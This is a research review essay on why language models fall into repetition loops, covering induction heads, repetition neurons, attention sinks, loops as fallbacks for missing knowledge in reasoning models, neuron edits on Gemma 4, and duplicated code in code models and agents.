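Here b is a constant vector and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any given input.

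In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first looked for the layers that most favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson" after prompts like "He hit Jack Jack Jack". They then amplified features in those layers one at a time, and called a feature a repetition feature if the resulting text scored above a threshold for repeated words.

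Yao and colleagues found repetition features in the middle and final layers of all three models, much like the neurons Hiraoka and Inui found. Amplifying the features increased repetition, but that follows from how the team selected them. Switching the features off gave better evidence, since it reduced repetition without harming the models' general performance.

### Two kinds of repetition with the same wording

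A language model can produce the same repeated text through different internal activity. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) showed this in *Repetitions are not all alike* by making models produce the same repetition from two different prompts. They cut 16,000 sentences from The Pile to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue each one with greedy decoding. The model fell into a repeating cycle in 82% of cases.

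Mahaut and Franzon used these openings as the natural prompts, adding the model's own text up to the start of the cycle where necessary. For the second condition, they removed the opening and gave the model only two copies of the repeated passage, which were in effect in-context examples. The model continued the same cycle in every case.

After natural prompts, the model gave the repeating tokens high probability from the first cycle. After the bare copies, the probability started much lower and rose steeply around the second cycle. By the later cycles, it was high in both conditions.

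Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how much each attention head favoured the token that continued the cycle over the most likely alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, contributed in both conditions. With natural prompts, their contribution peaked only after the context contained two identical passages, so the model may have started to loop in some other way and then begun copying from its own output.

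Other heads behaved differently in the two conditions. A head in layer 8 favoured the cycle after natural text but worked against it after bare copies, while one in layer 10 contributed only after bare copies. Overall, many heads contributed slightly to the cycle after natural text, and none worked strongly against it. After bare copies, most heads had little effect and a few increasingly favoured a different token.

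The two kinds of loop also responded differently to random sampling. When the prompt already contained several cycles, bare-copy prompts produced almost the same text as under greedy decoding, even with a high p in top-p sampling. Natural prompts still led to repetition, but often of different text. In one example, greedy decoding repeated the title of a *Mortal Kombat* download. Sampling after the natural prompt produced a loop about a *Justice League* film at p = 0.2 and no loop at p = 1. Sampling after the bare copies produced the *Mortal Kombat* loop at every setting.

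The natural prompts were selected because they led to these loops, which weakens the comparison. They also contain an introduction that makes the repeated passage more predictable, so some of the early difference in confidence may come from the other prompts lacking one. The measurements of individual heads are correlational, since Mahaut and Franzon did not ablate the heads. Pythia-70M, the smallest model, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions.

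Still, the results affect how we should interpret a loop, because we can't tell from its wording how it began, and the internal differences shrink as it continues. If a loop contains evidence about what the model failed to represent, the first cycle or two are the best place to look.

### Why very long repetition can break down

Some language models also fail in the opposite way, eventually writing unrelated text when told to repeat one word many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the attention sink, the tendency of attention heads to place much of their weight on the first token. A head's weights must add up to one, and the first token seems to absorb weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

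In LLaMA-2, the sink develops in two stages. Heads in the first attention layer usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens, so it can attend only to itself, which gives it a distinctive output. In the next layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to that output by adding very large values to the token's vector, which then attracts attention throughout the later layers.

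A long run of one word imitates the first token. Suppose k other tokens come before n copies of the word, and every attention score lies between −B and B. The total attention weight on those k tokens is then at most

k·e^B / (n·e^(−B)) = k·e^(2B) / n

This shrinks towards zero as n grows. RoPE rotates the queries and keys but not the values, so in the first layer every copy of the word has the same value, and any weighted average of those values is also the same. The output at the last copy is therefore nearly what it would be if that copy were the only token in the text.

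The sink neurons then respond to the repeated words as if each were the first token. Heads in later layers give these words far too much attention, and the model stops performing the task. When Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons to zero, the abnormally large vectors shrank for both the first token and the repeated words. Creating false sinks took from about 450 copies in LLaMA-1 to 4,000 in Llama-3.

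This explanation has limits. Some words never created false sinks in LLaMA-2, and other models did not identify the first token in exactly the same way. The explanation also covers only runs of a single token, because a looping sentence contains different tokens with different values, and their average need not resemble the output of a lone first token. Where the explanation applies, the failure comes from how attention identifies the start of a text, and doesn't show whether the model knows what the word means.

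### Copying words and copying meanings

The circuits described so far copy particular tokens. Olsson and colleagues also found a head that copies random sequences and can help translate between English, French and German by attending to the corresponding word in the other language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

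Feucht and colleagues separated the two kinds of head with words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the position just before the word, a token induction head needs to carry only "w". If a head's output there also makes "ax" more likely one step later, the head probably carries information about the whole word. They scored every head in four models by inserting its output into a text without the earlier occurrence of the word and measuring how much more likely the second token became. The heads that scored highest usually attended to the last token of a word, while token induction heads attended to the next token to copy.

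Feucht and colleagues then gave the models lists of ten words followed by matching lists of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept induction heads impaired the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. Ablating token induction heads impaired the copying of nonsense tokens much more than it impaired tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and some heads in Llama-2 seem to serve both functions.

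With 32 token induction heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it had been copying word for word, changing "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short piece of Python code in a different style without changing what the code did. Perhaps loops that repeat an idea in new words rely more on concept induction heads, but these experiments did not test that.

Feucht and colleagues also tested whether concept induction heads carry meanings independently of language. They recorded the heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, then inserted them into the model while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". This is good evidence that the heads copy a representation of meaning that the model can express in several languages.

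These ablations show what trained models use, but a model might still need to learn literal copying before it can learn anything more abstract. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training two models, with a billion parameters each, on the same text from The Pile. They trained one normally. For the other, they left out the loss on any token that completed a sequence of two or more tokens already seen in the same context, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The model still received these tokens as input, but it got no direct training signal for predicting them.

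The altered training weakened copying. Accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. Only one of the 128 attention heads became very good at finding the token to copy, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the ten best remaining heads lowered the correct token's score.

The altered model nevertheless learned abstract in-context tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. In these tasks, the model had to answer from its own knowledge, for example by naming a country's capital after seeing a few examples for other countries. The altered model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. In some tasks, the examples can include the correct answer by chance, which gives an advantage to copying. When Sahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the altered model did better on 26 of 28 tasks.

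A stricter version also left out tokens similar to those a model could copy, such as the same word with different spacing before it. This removed more than half of the training signal. The model trained this way did worse than the ordinary model on most of the standard tasks, but better on 16 of 26 when the examples could not contain the answer. Sahin and colleagues point out that this version also removes useful information unrelated to copying.

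These results weaken Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Their measure of in-context learning, how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th tokens, got worse during the altered training even as the model learned the abstract tasks. When Sahin and colleagues measured only tokens that literal copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump also disappeared. The original measure evidently reflected copying more than in-context learning in general.

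A model can lose much of its ability to copy text literally and still use concepts, so the two abilities are at least partly separate.

### Repeats in proteins

Copying can also reflect a real property of the data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins contain several similar segments, often because part of a gene was duplicated during evolution. Protein language models learn from these chains much as text models learn from words, commonly by predicting hidden amino acids. When an amino acid is hidden in one copy of a segment, the matching position in another copy is often the best clue to what it is.

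Induction heads in protein language models detect repeated segments within a protein. Mutations make natural copies diverge, so the repeats often match only approximately, and a model that always copied exactly would make mistakes. A circuit that finds these repeats still represents a real feature of the protein.

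## Does a loop mark the point where a model's knowledge runs out?

Copying heads can keep a loop going, but something has to start it. A loop might start when a network lacks the next fact, or the next step of a proof, and copies something it has already written instead. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic case for this idea in *From Loops to Oops*. They classify both repetition and hallucination (plausible but false statements) as fallback behaviors, which appear when a model lacks the information a task requires.

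### Asking for more facts than exist

Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions about well-known topics, each with at most 15 correct answers, and prompted models to list 25 answers per question. One prompt began "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colors, so after the fifth a model has no correct answer left. The researchers labeled an answer a repetition if it had already appeared, and otherwise labeled it correct or hallucinated.

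The Pythia models suit this test because they differ in size but learned from the same data. Under greedy decoding, the smaller ones mostly repeated earlier answers. The larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but also more false ones. Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, and later versions gave more correct answers and more hallucinations. In most cases, training a model to follow instructions also made it repeat less and hallucinate more.

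The researchers use these results to order the fallbacks from simple to complex: exact repetition, then degenerate text, then hallucination. "Degenerate text" means output that follows a repetitive pattern without exact copying, such as the same facts in different words. Stronger models shift toward the more complex fallbacks, but within a single response models shift toward the simpler ones. Pythia-12B, for example, almost always gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repetitions.

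Part of the order within a response comes from the way the researchers counted. An answer can't count as a repetition until it has appeared once, and there are at most 15 correct answers to give. The statistical test compared the real lists with random orderings, which can place a repetition before the answer it repeats. But the counting doesn't force a model to give false answers before it starts repeating the correct ones, so that part of the order is more informative.

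The number 25 in the prompt might also make models behave oddly. When Ivgi and colleagues removed it, the trend remained. Between the smaller and larger Pythia models, average repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

The researchers then asked about invented people, such as by requesting a list of manga by Haru Tanemura, who doesn't exist. False answers made up about 15% of the output of Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% for larger ones, while repetitions made up a smaller share of the larger models' output. None of the models could have known any facts about Tanemura, so the absence of a loop does not show that a model has the facts it is presenting.

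Attempts to suppress loops can hide a gap in a model's knowledge in the same way. Raising the temperature made Pythia-12B repeat less, but it hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Nearly all the instruction-trained models tested hallucinated more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

### Guessing in newer models

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had reason to discourage guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it fails to answer correctly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind it, reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly.

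Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the test with 57% accuracy, while Artificial Analysis listed the lowest hallucination rate, 17%, for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20. Even that model guessed wrongly on about one in six of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. No model was among both the three most accurate entries and the three with the lowest hallucination rates, so the tendency to guess does not depend only on how much a model knows. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which makes later scores hard to compare with these.

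Short factual questions give a model little opportunity to loop, so these figures don't test the order of fallbacks. But they confirm that fluent answers without repetition often come from models that lack the relevant fact.

### Looping on mathematics problems

Reasoning models have more opportunity to loop because their responses are long. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. All nine looped under greedy decoding, and smaller models looped more than larger ones in the same family. Among the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its R1 model's output, the looping rate was 76% with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% with 32 billion. The earlier figures for OpenThinker3-1.5B (30%) and its teacher, QwQ-32B (4%), come from the same test.

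If loops mark a lack of knowledge, they should be more common on harder problems. For each model, the researchers picked the 20 hardest and 20 easiest problems according to that model's own accuracy at temperature 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. If half of all problems were hard, a loop would raise the probability that a problem is hard from 50% to 80%, while a response without a loop would lower it only to 36%.

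The same model produced the loop about letter pairs in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut off its response where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 check whether each contained a key insight into the problem. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's. At temperature 1, the counts were 32 and 8. The student could therefore produce a useful next step, but gave it too little probability for greedy decoding to select it.

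### How a hard step turns into a loop

A model that can't identify the right next step could still guess one, as the larger Pythia models did with facts. Proposition 3.1 in the paper explains why greedy decoding may choose repetition instead.

Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation. In situation i, the training data contains a progress-making action aᵢ with probability 1 − p, and an easy action a₀ with probability p. The easy action is the same everywhere. In mathematical reasoning, it might be restating the problem. Now suppose the learner cannot distinguish the n situations. It has to give the same probabilities in all of them, so its average training loss is

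loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σᵢ log qᵢ

where q₀ and qᵢ are the probabilities it gives to a₀ and aᵢ. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the loss is smallest when each one equals the weight in front of its logarithm:

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3, a learner that can distinguish the situations gives the correct progress-making action a probability of 0.7, so greedy decoding chooses it. With n = 5, a learner that can't distinguish them gives each progress-making action a probability of only 0.7/5 = 0.14, so greedy decoding chooses the easy action, which has a probability of 0.3. The switch to the easy action happens at n = 3, when the probability of each progress-making action falls below 0.3, from 0.35 at n = 2 to 0.23.

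The learner still assigns progress a total probability of 70%, but splits it among five options, so the easy action, at 30%, is the most likely single choice. If that action leads back to the same situation, greedy decoding chooses it again, producing a loop. Low temperatures have nearly the same effect. At T = 0.2, the chance of the easy action rises to about 90%.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters to navigate a star graph, a network in which several separate paths lead from a central root. Each problem gave a list of connections with randomly assigned labels, a start node next to the root, and a goal at the end of one path. At each step, the walks in the training data moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the root was hard, because every other node had one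 way forward.

On graphs with five long paths, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the root under greedy decoding. It reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, while picking a path at random would succeed 20% of the time. With shorter paths, the model learned to favour the correct path at the root, and the looping disappeared. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism, at least in a small artificial task.

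These loops showed that the model had not learned to tell some situations apart. It was not missing a fact, because the prompt always contained every connection it needed. A real reasoning model could fall into the same loop because it lacks a fact, fails to use one that is in the prompt, or is too small to learn the step.

### Loops where little is missing

The second mechanism in the paper needs no hard step. In another version of the task, each training walk took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start whenever it reached the wrong end. The correct probability for each path was therefore 0.2, and the model's probabilities were typically within about 0.05 of that. But its small errors persisted across visits. The same path ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the start, whereas independent errors would give about 20%.

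Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a loop. The model entered its most-visited path nearly 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases, compared with about 99% with random sampling. Copying the previous choice does not fully explain the preference, because the second-ranked path also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selected it.

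Pipis and colleagues then changed the training walks so that paths already visited became slightly less likely. The model trained on these walks never repeated a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. A transformer of this size can evidently keep track of which paths it has tried, but using that information would not have improved its predictions on the original training data.

Raising the temperature can help distinguish the two mechanisms. When the errors were small, walks at temperature 1 were about as long as those in the training data. In a version of the hard task whose training walks sometimes tried wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 were still 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's. On the AIME problems, the OpenThinker students also wrote longer responses than their teacher at high temperature, where most of the looping had disappeared. This fits a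 lasting difficulty with some steps.

Real reasoning models also loop when they already have what they need. In one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It left a digit out of a sum, reached a contradiction, and restarted several times with the same mistake. Later it had to list sets of three digits that add up to 17. It found all three valid sets but kept rechecking them instead of moving on. When the researchers gave this text to the teacher, a stronger model, all five of its greedy continuations also got stuck. The text already contained the result of that step, so missing knowledge can't easily explain the loop. Perhaps the repetitive text itself misled the teacher.

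Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models were the only ones that looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This kind of loop was more common on easy problems because the models solved those more often.

Once a loop has started, continuing it may even be the correct prediction. Pipis and colleagues made one in a thousand training examples a walk that only looped between the start and the root. The model's probability of jumping back to the start then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant or drifted down.

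A perfect predictor would behave similarly. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while a looping walk always does. Each round therefore multiplies the odds that the walk is a looping one by about 4.8, and five rounds raise the probability from 0.1% to 71%. Rare repetition in ordinary training text could likewise teach a model to continue a loop that started for some other reason.

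### What happens before the wording repeats

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, produced statement loops in 45% of its responses to their 700 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The rates for numerical loops were much closer, at 17% and 19%.

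The two kinds also seem to start differently. Numerical loops tend to begin during long calculations, when a run of digits such as 0.0000 fills the recent text and the model continues the pattern. Statement loops usually follow an impasse, in which the model finds no solution but keeps starting new attempts, often with "But" or "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, such words were most frequent and received the most attention just before the repetition began.

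Duan and colleagues used the network's internal activity to predict statement loops. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score xᵢ, which is high when the activity resembles that of a loop. The program then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score of normal text, so only a sustained rise makes the total grow. The program raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it detected between 64% and 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition began, by an average of 37 to 51 sentences.

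It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Loops made up about half of the test sets, but they are usually rarer. If 5% of responses looped, and a detector caught 74% of loops but wrongly flagged 28% of normal responses, only about one in eight of its alarms would be correct.

This early signal shows that the network's state changes well before its wording repeats, but it doesn't show that an impasse causes the change. A researcher could test whether it does by supplying the missing step when the signal first appears and checking whether the loop still forms.

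Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures for two Qwen-based families look more consistent with the earlier result when the kinds of loop are separate:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
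| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, statement loops became rarer as model size increased, while numerical loops showed no consistent decline. Six models are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern is consistent with larger models getting stuck less often while still tending to continue repeated digits.

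### Stopping a loop without supplying the fact

The most direct way to separate a loop from its trigger is to change the network so that it loops less, without teaching it anything new. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes trying this on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. The researchers asked for long factual lists, including the 88 constellations in alphabetical order. With its reasoning mode off, the small model Gemma 4 E2B looped in seven of eight responses to that prompt. In one looping response, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and ended with Virgo, but entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans".

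The loop began when the model had almost no correct names left to continue with. Virgo is 86th in the alphabetical list of constellations, with only Volans and Vulpecula after it. The model had skipped about 40 names, so it reached the end of the alphabet with 41 numbers still to fill. Asking for 25 colors in the Olympic rings creates much the same problem, because there are too few correct answers to fill the list. The model might still have been able to name many of the constellations it skipped, so the loop doesn't show that it knew only about 47.

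The researchers looked for parts of the network to edit by ablating each layer's components in turn on a looping response and measuring how the probability of the repeated token changed. They then ranked individual neurons by their estimated effect on that token and tested the most promising edits on complete responses. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output reduced loops from 13 in 128 responses to zero. On rephrased and new prompts, however, the same edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, preventing five and introducing three.

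The final edits were larger in most models. They changed two neurons in E2B, three in E4B, and 1,062 in the 31B model. In the 26B model, they switched off three experts, which are subnetworks used only for some tokens. On prompts and random seeds not used to choose the edits, total loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 responses. Most of the improvement came from E4B, where loops fell from 18 to 2, and the 31B model, where they fell from 13 to 3. In the 26B model, they fell only from 9 to 6, and random edits of the same size did about as well.

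All of these loops occurred on rephrased versions of the prompts used to choose the edits. The two new prompts, which asked for US states and chemical elements, produced no loops before or after editing. The results therefore don't show that the edits would prevent loops on other tasks.

The researchers also don't claim to have found a circuit for looping. They repeated their analysis on six more loops in each of two models, and the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they had edited. Even between loops on the same prompt, the lists of the 100 highest-ranked neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in the 31B model. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated word, but the edit that prevented the loop was made in layer 10. That edit had almost no effect on any single token and seems to have worked by changing the course of the whole response.

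The edits did not make the lists much more complete. E4B gave 88% of the correct items before editing and 89% afterwards, and the 31B model gave 91% both times. E2B fell from 80% to 70%.

When the two larger models were allowed longer responses, editing reduced looping but increased self-correction that ran to the token limit. The researchers gave each model three difficult prompts and allowed up to about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Before editing, 26 of the 31B model's 48 responses ended in a loop, 6 kept self-correcting until the limit without settling into exact repetition, and 16 finished normally. After editing, 12 ended in a loop, 26 kept self-correcting until the limit, and 10 finished normally. The 26B model showed a similar shift.

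In one case, the 31B model was listing the episodes of the television series *The Wire*. It repeatedly proposed "The Detail" as the sixth episode, rejected it, and started again. "The Detail" is the second episode. The model apparently had enough information to reject the wrong answer but not to produce the right one.

Together, these results separate the copying mechanism from its trigger, the missing title. The edit stopped much of the repetition without supplying any titles, so a missing title is not enough on its own to produce exact repetition. The loop must also have depended on something else in the network that favours copying, probably including components like the induction heads and repetition neurons described earlier. The model still lacked the titles after the edit, but it responded with a different fallback.

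This argument is weak on what triggers the self-correction. The researchers consider the remaining failures consistent with gaps in factual knowledge, but they did not establish the cause. A simple test would be to put the episode titles in the prompt. If missing facts are the trigger, the self-correction should mostly disappear.

The researchers found a similar problem when they trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop begins. On 400 test prompts, the training removed all 181 loops that one detector had found, but 113 of those responses still ran to the token limit. Some may have been making progress when they were cut off. Judged by loop counts alone, this training would be a complete success, and the edited 31B model would seem improved even though it finished fewer of its difficult lists than before.

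## What does duplicated code show about a code model?

Loop counts are an even poorer guide in code than in prose, because working programs often repeat themselves. But programmers, unlike prose writers, can put a series of steps in a named function and call it wherever they need it. Such a function is an abstraction, one piece of code that covers many cases. A model that writes the same block again and again may still represent what the copies have in common.

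### Necessary and redundant repetition

Python functions all begin with `def`, and a good test file may consist of dozens of nearly identical lines. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Code Copycat Conundrum* that 3.3% of three-word sequences in human solutions to programming problems are repeats, compared with 0.88% in ordinary human text. A repetition detector therefore needs a human baseline for the same kind of task.

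Liu and colleagues tested 19 open code models from 2023 and early 2024, with 1.1 to 34 billion parameters. The models solved short problems from HumanEval, in Python and Java versions, and from MBPP, a larger set of basic Python exercises. They used greedy decoding with a limit of 512 tokens. One of the measures was

repeated lines = 100 × (1 − distinct lines / all lines)

A ten-line function that contains `return False` twice scores 10%, although nothing is wrong with it. The differences from human code on the Python problems were much too large for such cases to explain:

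| Measure | Human solutions | Median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated three-word sequences | 3.3% | 29.8% | 4.4–47.2% |
| Repeated lines | 0.5% | 17.2% | 1.3–35.7% |
| Nearly identical lines | 11.1% | 41.5% | 8.1–61.0% |

The researchers sorted the repetition into 20 patterns by hand. Seven occur within a line, such as a number that keeps repeating a digit, like 9999999999. Another seven involve whole lines, such as `assert count(0) == 1` followed by `assert count(1) == 1`. The other six involve blocks of code and were the most common in most models, especially whole functions that the model defined again.

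Of 10,399 repetitive outputs, 90% continued until they hit the token limit. Python rejects a file that ends in the middle of a statement, so an unfinished last copy can make a correct program fail. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that keeps the first copy and deletes the rest. This raised the average share of problems solved by six DeepSeek-Coder models from 10.8% to 33.3%. On average, the models had already written a working answer to more than a fifth of the problems but failed them because they didn't stop. These repeats therefore aren't evidence that the models misunderstood the problems.

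The researchers also conclude that training a model to follow instructions generally reduces repetition, but their figures are mixed. In all three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, the instruction-trained version repeated more than twice as many three-word sequences as the base version. One possible reason is that each prompt was just a function header with a description of the task, while such models are trained to respond to conversational prompts.

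### The same form with new contents

A code model can repeat the structure of its code while changing the contents, and counting identical lines misses this. In *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) call it structural repetition. They found it more often than exact repetition in the output of models such as CodeLlama and ChatGPT.

Their main example is a CodeLlama output with an endless chain of `elif` branches. In Python, `elif` means "else if" and introduces another condition for the program to check when the earlier ones have failed. Each branch had its own condition and its own statements. Python's grammar allows this, because its rule for an `if` statement is

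'if' test ':' suite ('elif' test ':' suite)* ['else' ':' suite]

A test is a condition, and a suite is the code that runs when the condition is true. The asterisk means that the part in parentheses can occur any number of times, so the rule shows where repetition can start. At the end of a suite, the model can write another `elif`, write `else`, or end the `if` statement. Once it writes `elif`, the grammar fixes the form of the branch, leaving only the test and suite to fill in.

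To detect such chains, Dong and colleagues translate the tokens into grammar symbols while the model is writing. The branches `elif n == 7: return "seven"` and `elif n == 8: return "eight"` both become "elif test : suite". If r(i) is the symbol at position i, a pattern of length L has repeated when

r(i + L) = r(i) for L positions in a row.

In the example, the probability of `elif` tended to rise with each new branch, as did the average probability of all the tokens in the branch. Dong and colleagues argue that these probabilities should fall because people rarely write very long chains. That doesn't follow, because a chain that is already long may be likely to continue even if long chains are rare. A function that handles the letters of the alphabet one at a time needs 26 branches, and anyone who has read 20 of them should expect a 21st. The researchers did not measure how often human-written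 chains of a given length continue, which is the relevant figure.

Induction heads could explain why `elif` recurs, but not where the new contents come from. Training that hides repeated phrases from attention greatly reduced repetition in Li and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments but did little here. On prompts chosen to cause loops, none of the resulting model's outputs ended naturally. The method also cut success on ordinary HumanEval problems from 30% to 14%, so general damage to the model may have masked some benefit.

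Dong and colleagues instead lower the score of tokens that continue a structural pattern, multiplying it by 0.9 for each repetition, so ten repetitions reduce it to about 35% of its original value. With this penalty, 91% of outputs on loop-prone prompts from standard benchmarks ended naturally, compared with none under greedy decoding.

One of these prompts asked for a function that counts the prime digits in a hexadecimal number. Without the penalty, the model wrote a line that removed 16 from a list, then one for 17, one for 18, and so on until it ran out of tokens. With the penalty, it wrote a short loop that tests each digit for divisors. The model could evidently produce the general procedure, so the chain of special cases did not show that it lacked one.

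Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear why models fall into structural repetition. They suspect that training on code makes it worse, because CodeLlama repeated more than Llama 2, the general model it is based on. But they had collected prompts on which CodeLlama and other code models repeated themselves, which biases the comparison in Llama 2's favour.

### Copying a bug from the surrounding code

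A model that adopts the naming style of the file it is working in is using context correctly, since the file shows what the programmer wants. But the same tendency is a problem when the file contains a mistake, because the model may copy it.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the first part of a solution with one operator reversed. In one problem, the function must report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. CodeGen-2B, a small code model, solved 54.9% of problems when the given code was correct but only 3.1% when it contained the reversed operator, which was worse than the 9.3% it solved when given no code at all.

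A correct continuation was often still possible. In the bank problem, the variable now holds the balance with its sign reversed, so the function only has to check whether the variable goes above zero. A model that tracked the variable's value could work this out. CodeGen-2B apparently continued as if the earlier code were correct, which is a shortcut in the sense used here. But programmers rarely compensate for a bug this way, so even an excellent predictor of human code might give the right continuation a low probability.

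The bug did affect token probabilities. When Dinh and colleagues used one model's token probabilities to pick out the least expected line and had another model rewrite it, CodeGen-2B's success rate rose to 24.9%.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 real bugs from Java projects. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and compared the line it wrote next with both the original bug and the later fix. The models reproduced the bug about as often as the fix, and 44% of their buggy lines matched the original bug exactly. For GPT-4o, the figure was 83%.

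At least three things could produce such a match. The model may have memorized the faulty file, which was public for years. It may have copied from the code just above. Or the mistake may just be easy to make. In one example, both the programmer and GPT-3.5 set up `iterator2` from the object `p1` instead of `p2`. A line that sets up `iterator1` from `p1` would naturally come first, and copying it while changing only `iterator1` to `iterator2` gives this bug. Guo and colleagues' main comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Renaming the variables throughout the file would help separate them, because it disrupts recall of the original but leaves the local pattern intact.

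Newer models seem less likely to copy a flaw from an example. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, describes a test in which some prompts contained vulnerable code and others a patched version. Modern models mostly did not reproduce a vulnerability after seeing it once. This test is easier than Dinh and colleagues' task, where the model has to build on the faulty code. It also doesn't show what happens when a project repeats the same flaw in many files.

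### Duplicates in the training data

Liu and colleagues found that the data used to train code models contains functions that programmers copied with small changes, old versions left in as comments, and long runs of similar tests. They suggest that models learn to repeat from such material. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on a cleaned version of the data.

The effect of duplicates on test scores is better established. In 2019, Miltiadis Allamanis showed that near-copies shared between training and test sets could inflate the measured performance of code models by as much as 100%. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the test files have a near-copy in the training data. A model that gets 90% of those files right and 40% of the rest scores 50% overall, even though it gets only 40% right on new code.

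A memorized sorting routine is fine for someone who needs a standard one. It is a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure how well the model writes code it hasn't seen. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) warns that copies of the tools AI agents call to carry out tasks can also contaminate benchmark splits, as duplicated code can.

### Duplication by current coding agents

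In recent tests, coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps, more typically finish a program but include too many versions of the same logic. The endless function definitions of 2023 are not the main problem in these tests, though small models can still get stuck repeating themselves, as Qwen3-4B did on tables and JSON in Chen and Wang's tests.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents based on 15 models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, build programs in three to eight stages. At each stage, an agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements. Structurally duplicated code grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of other wasteful patterns hardly changed.

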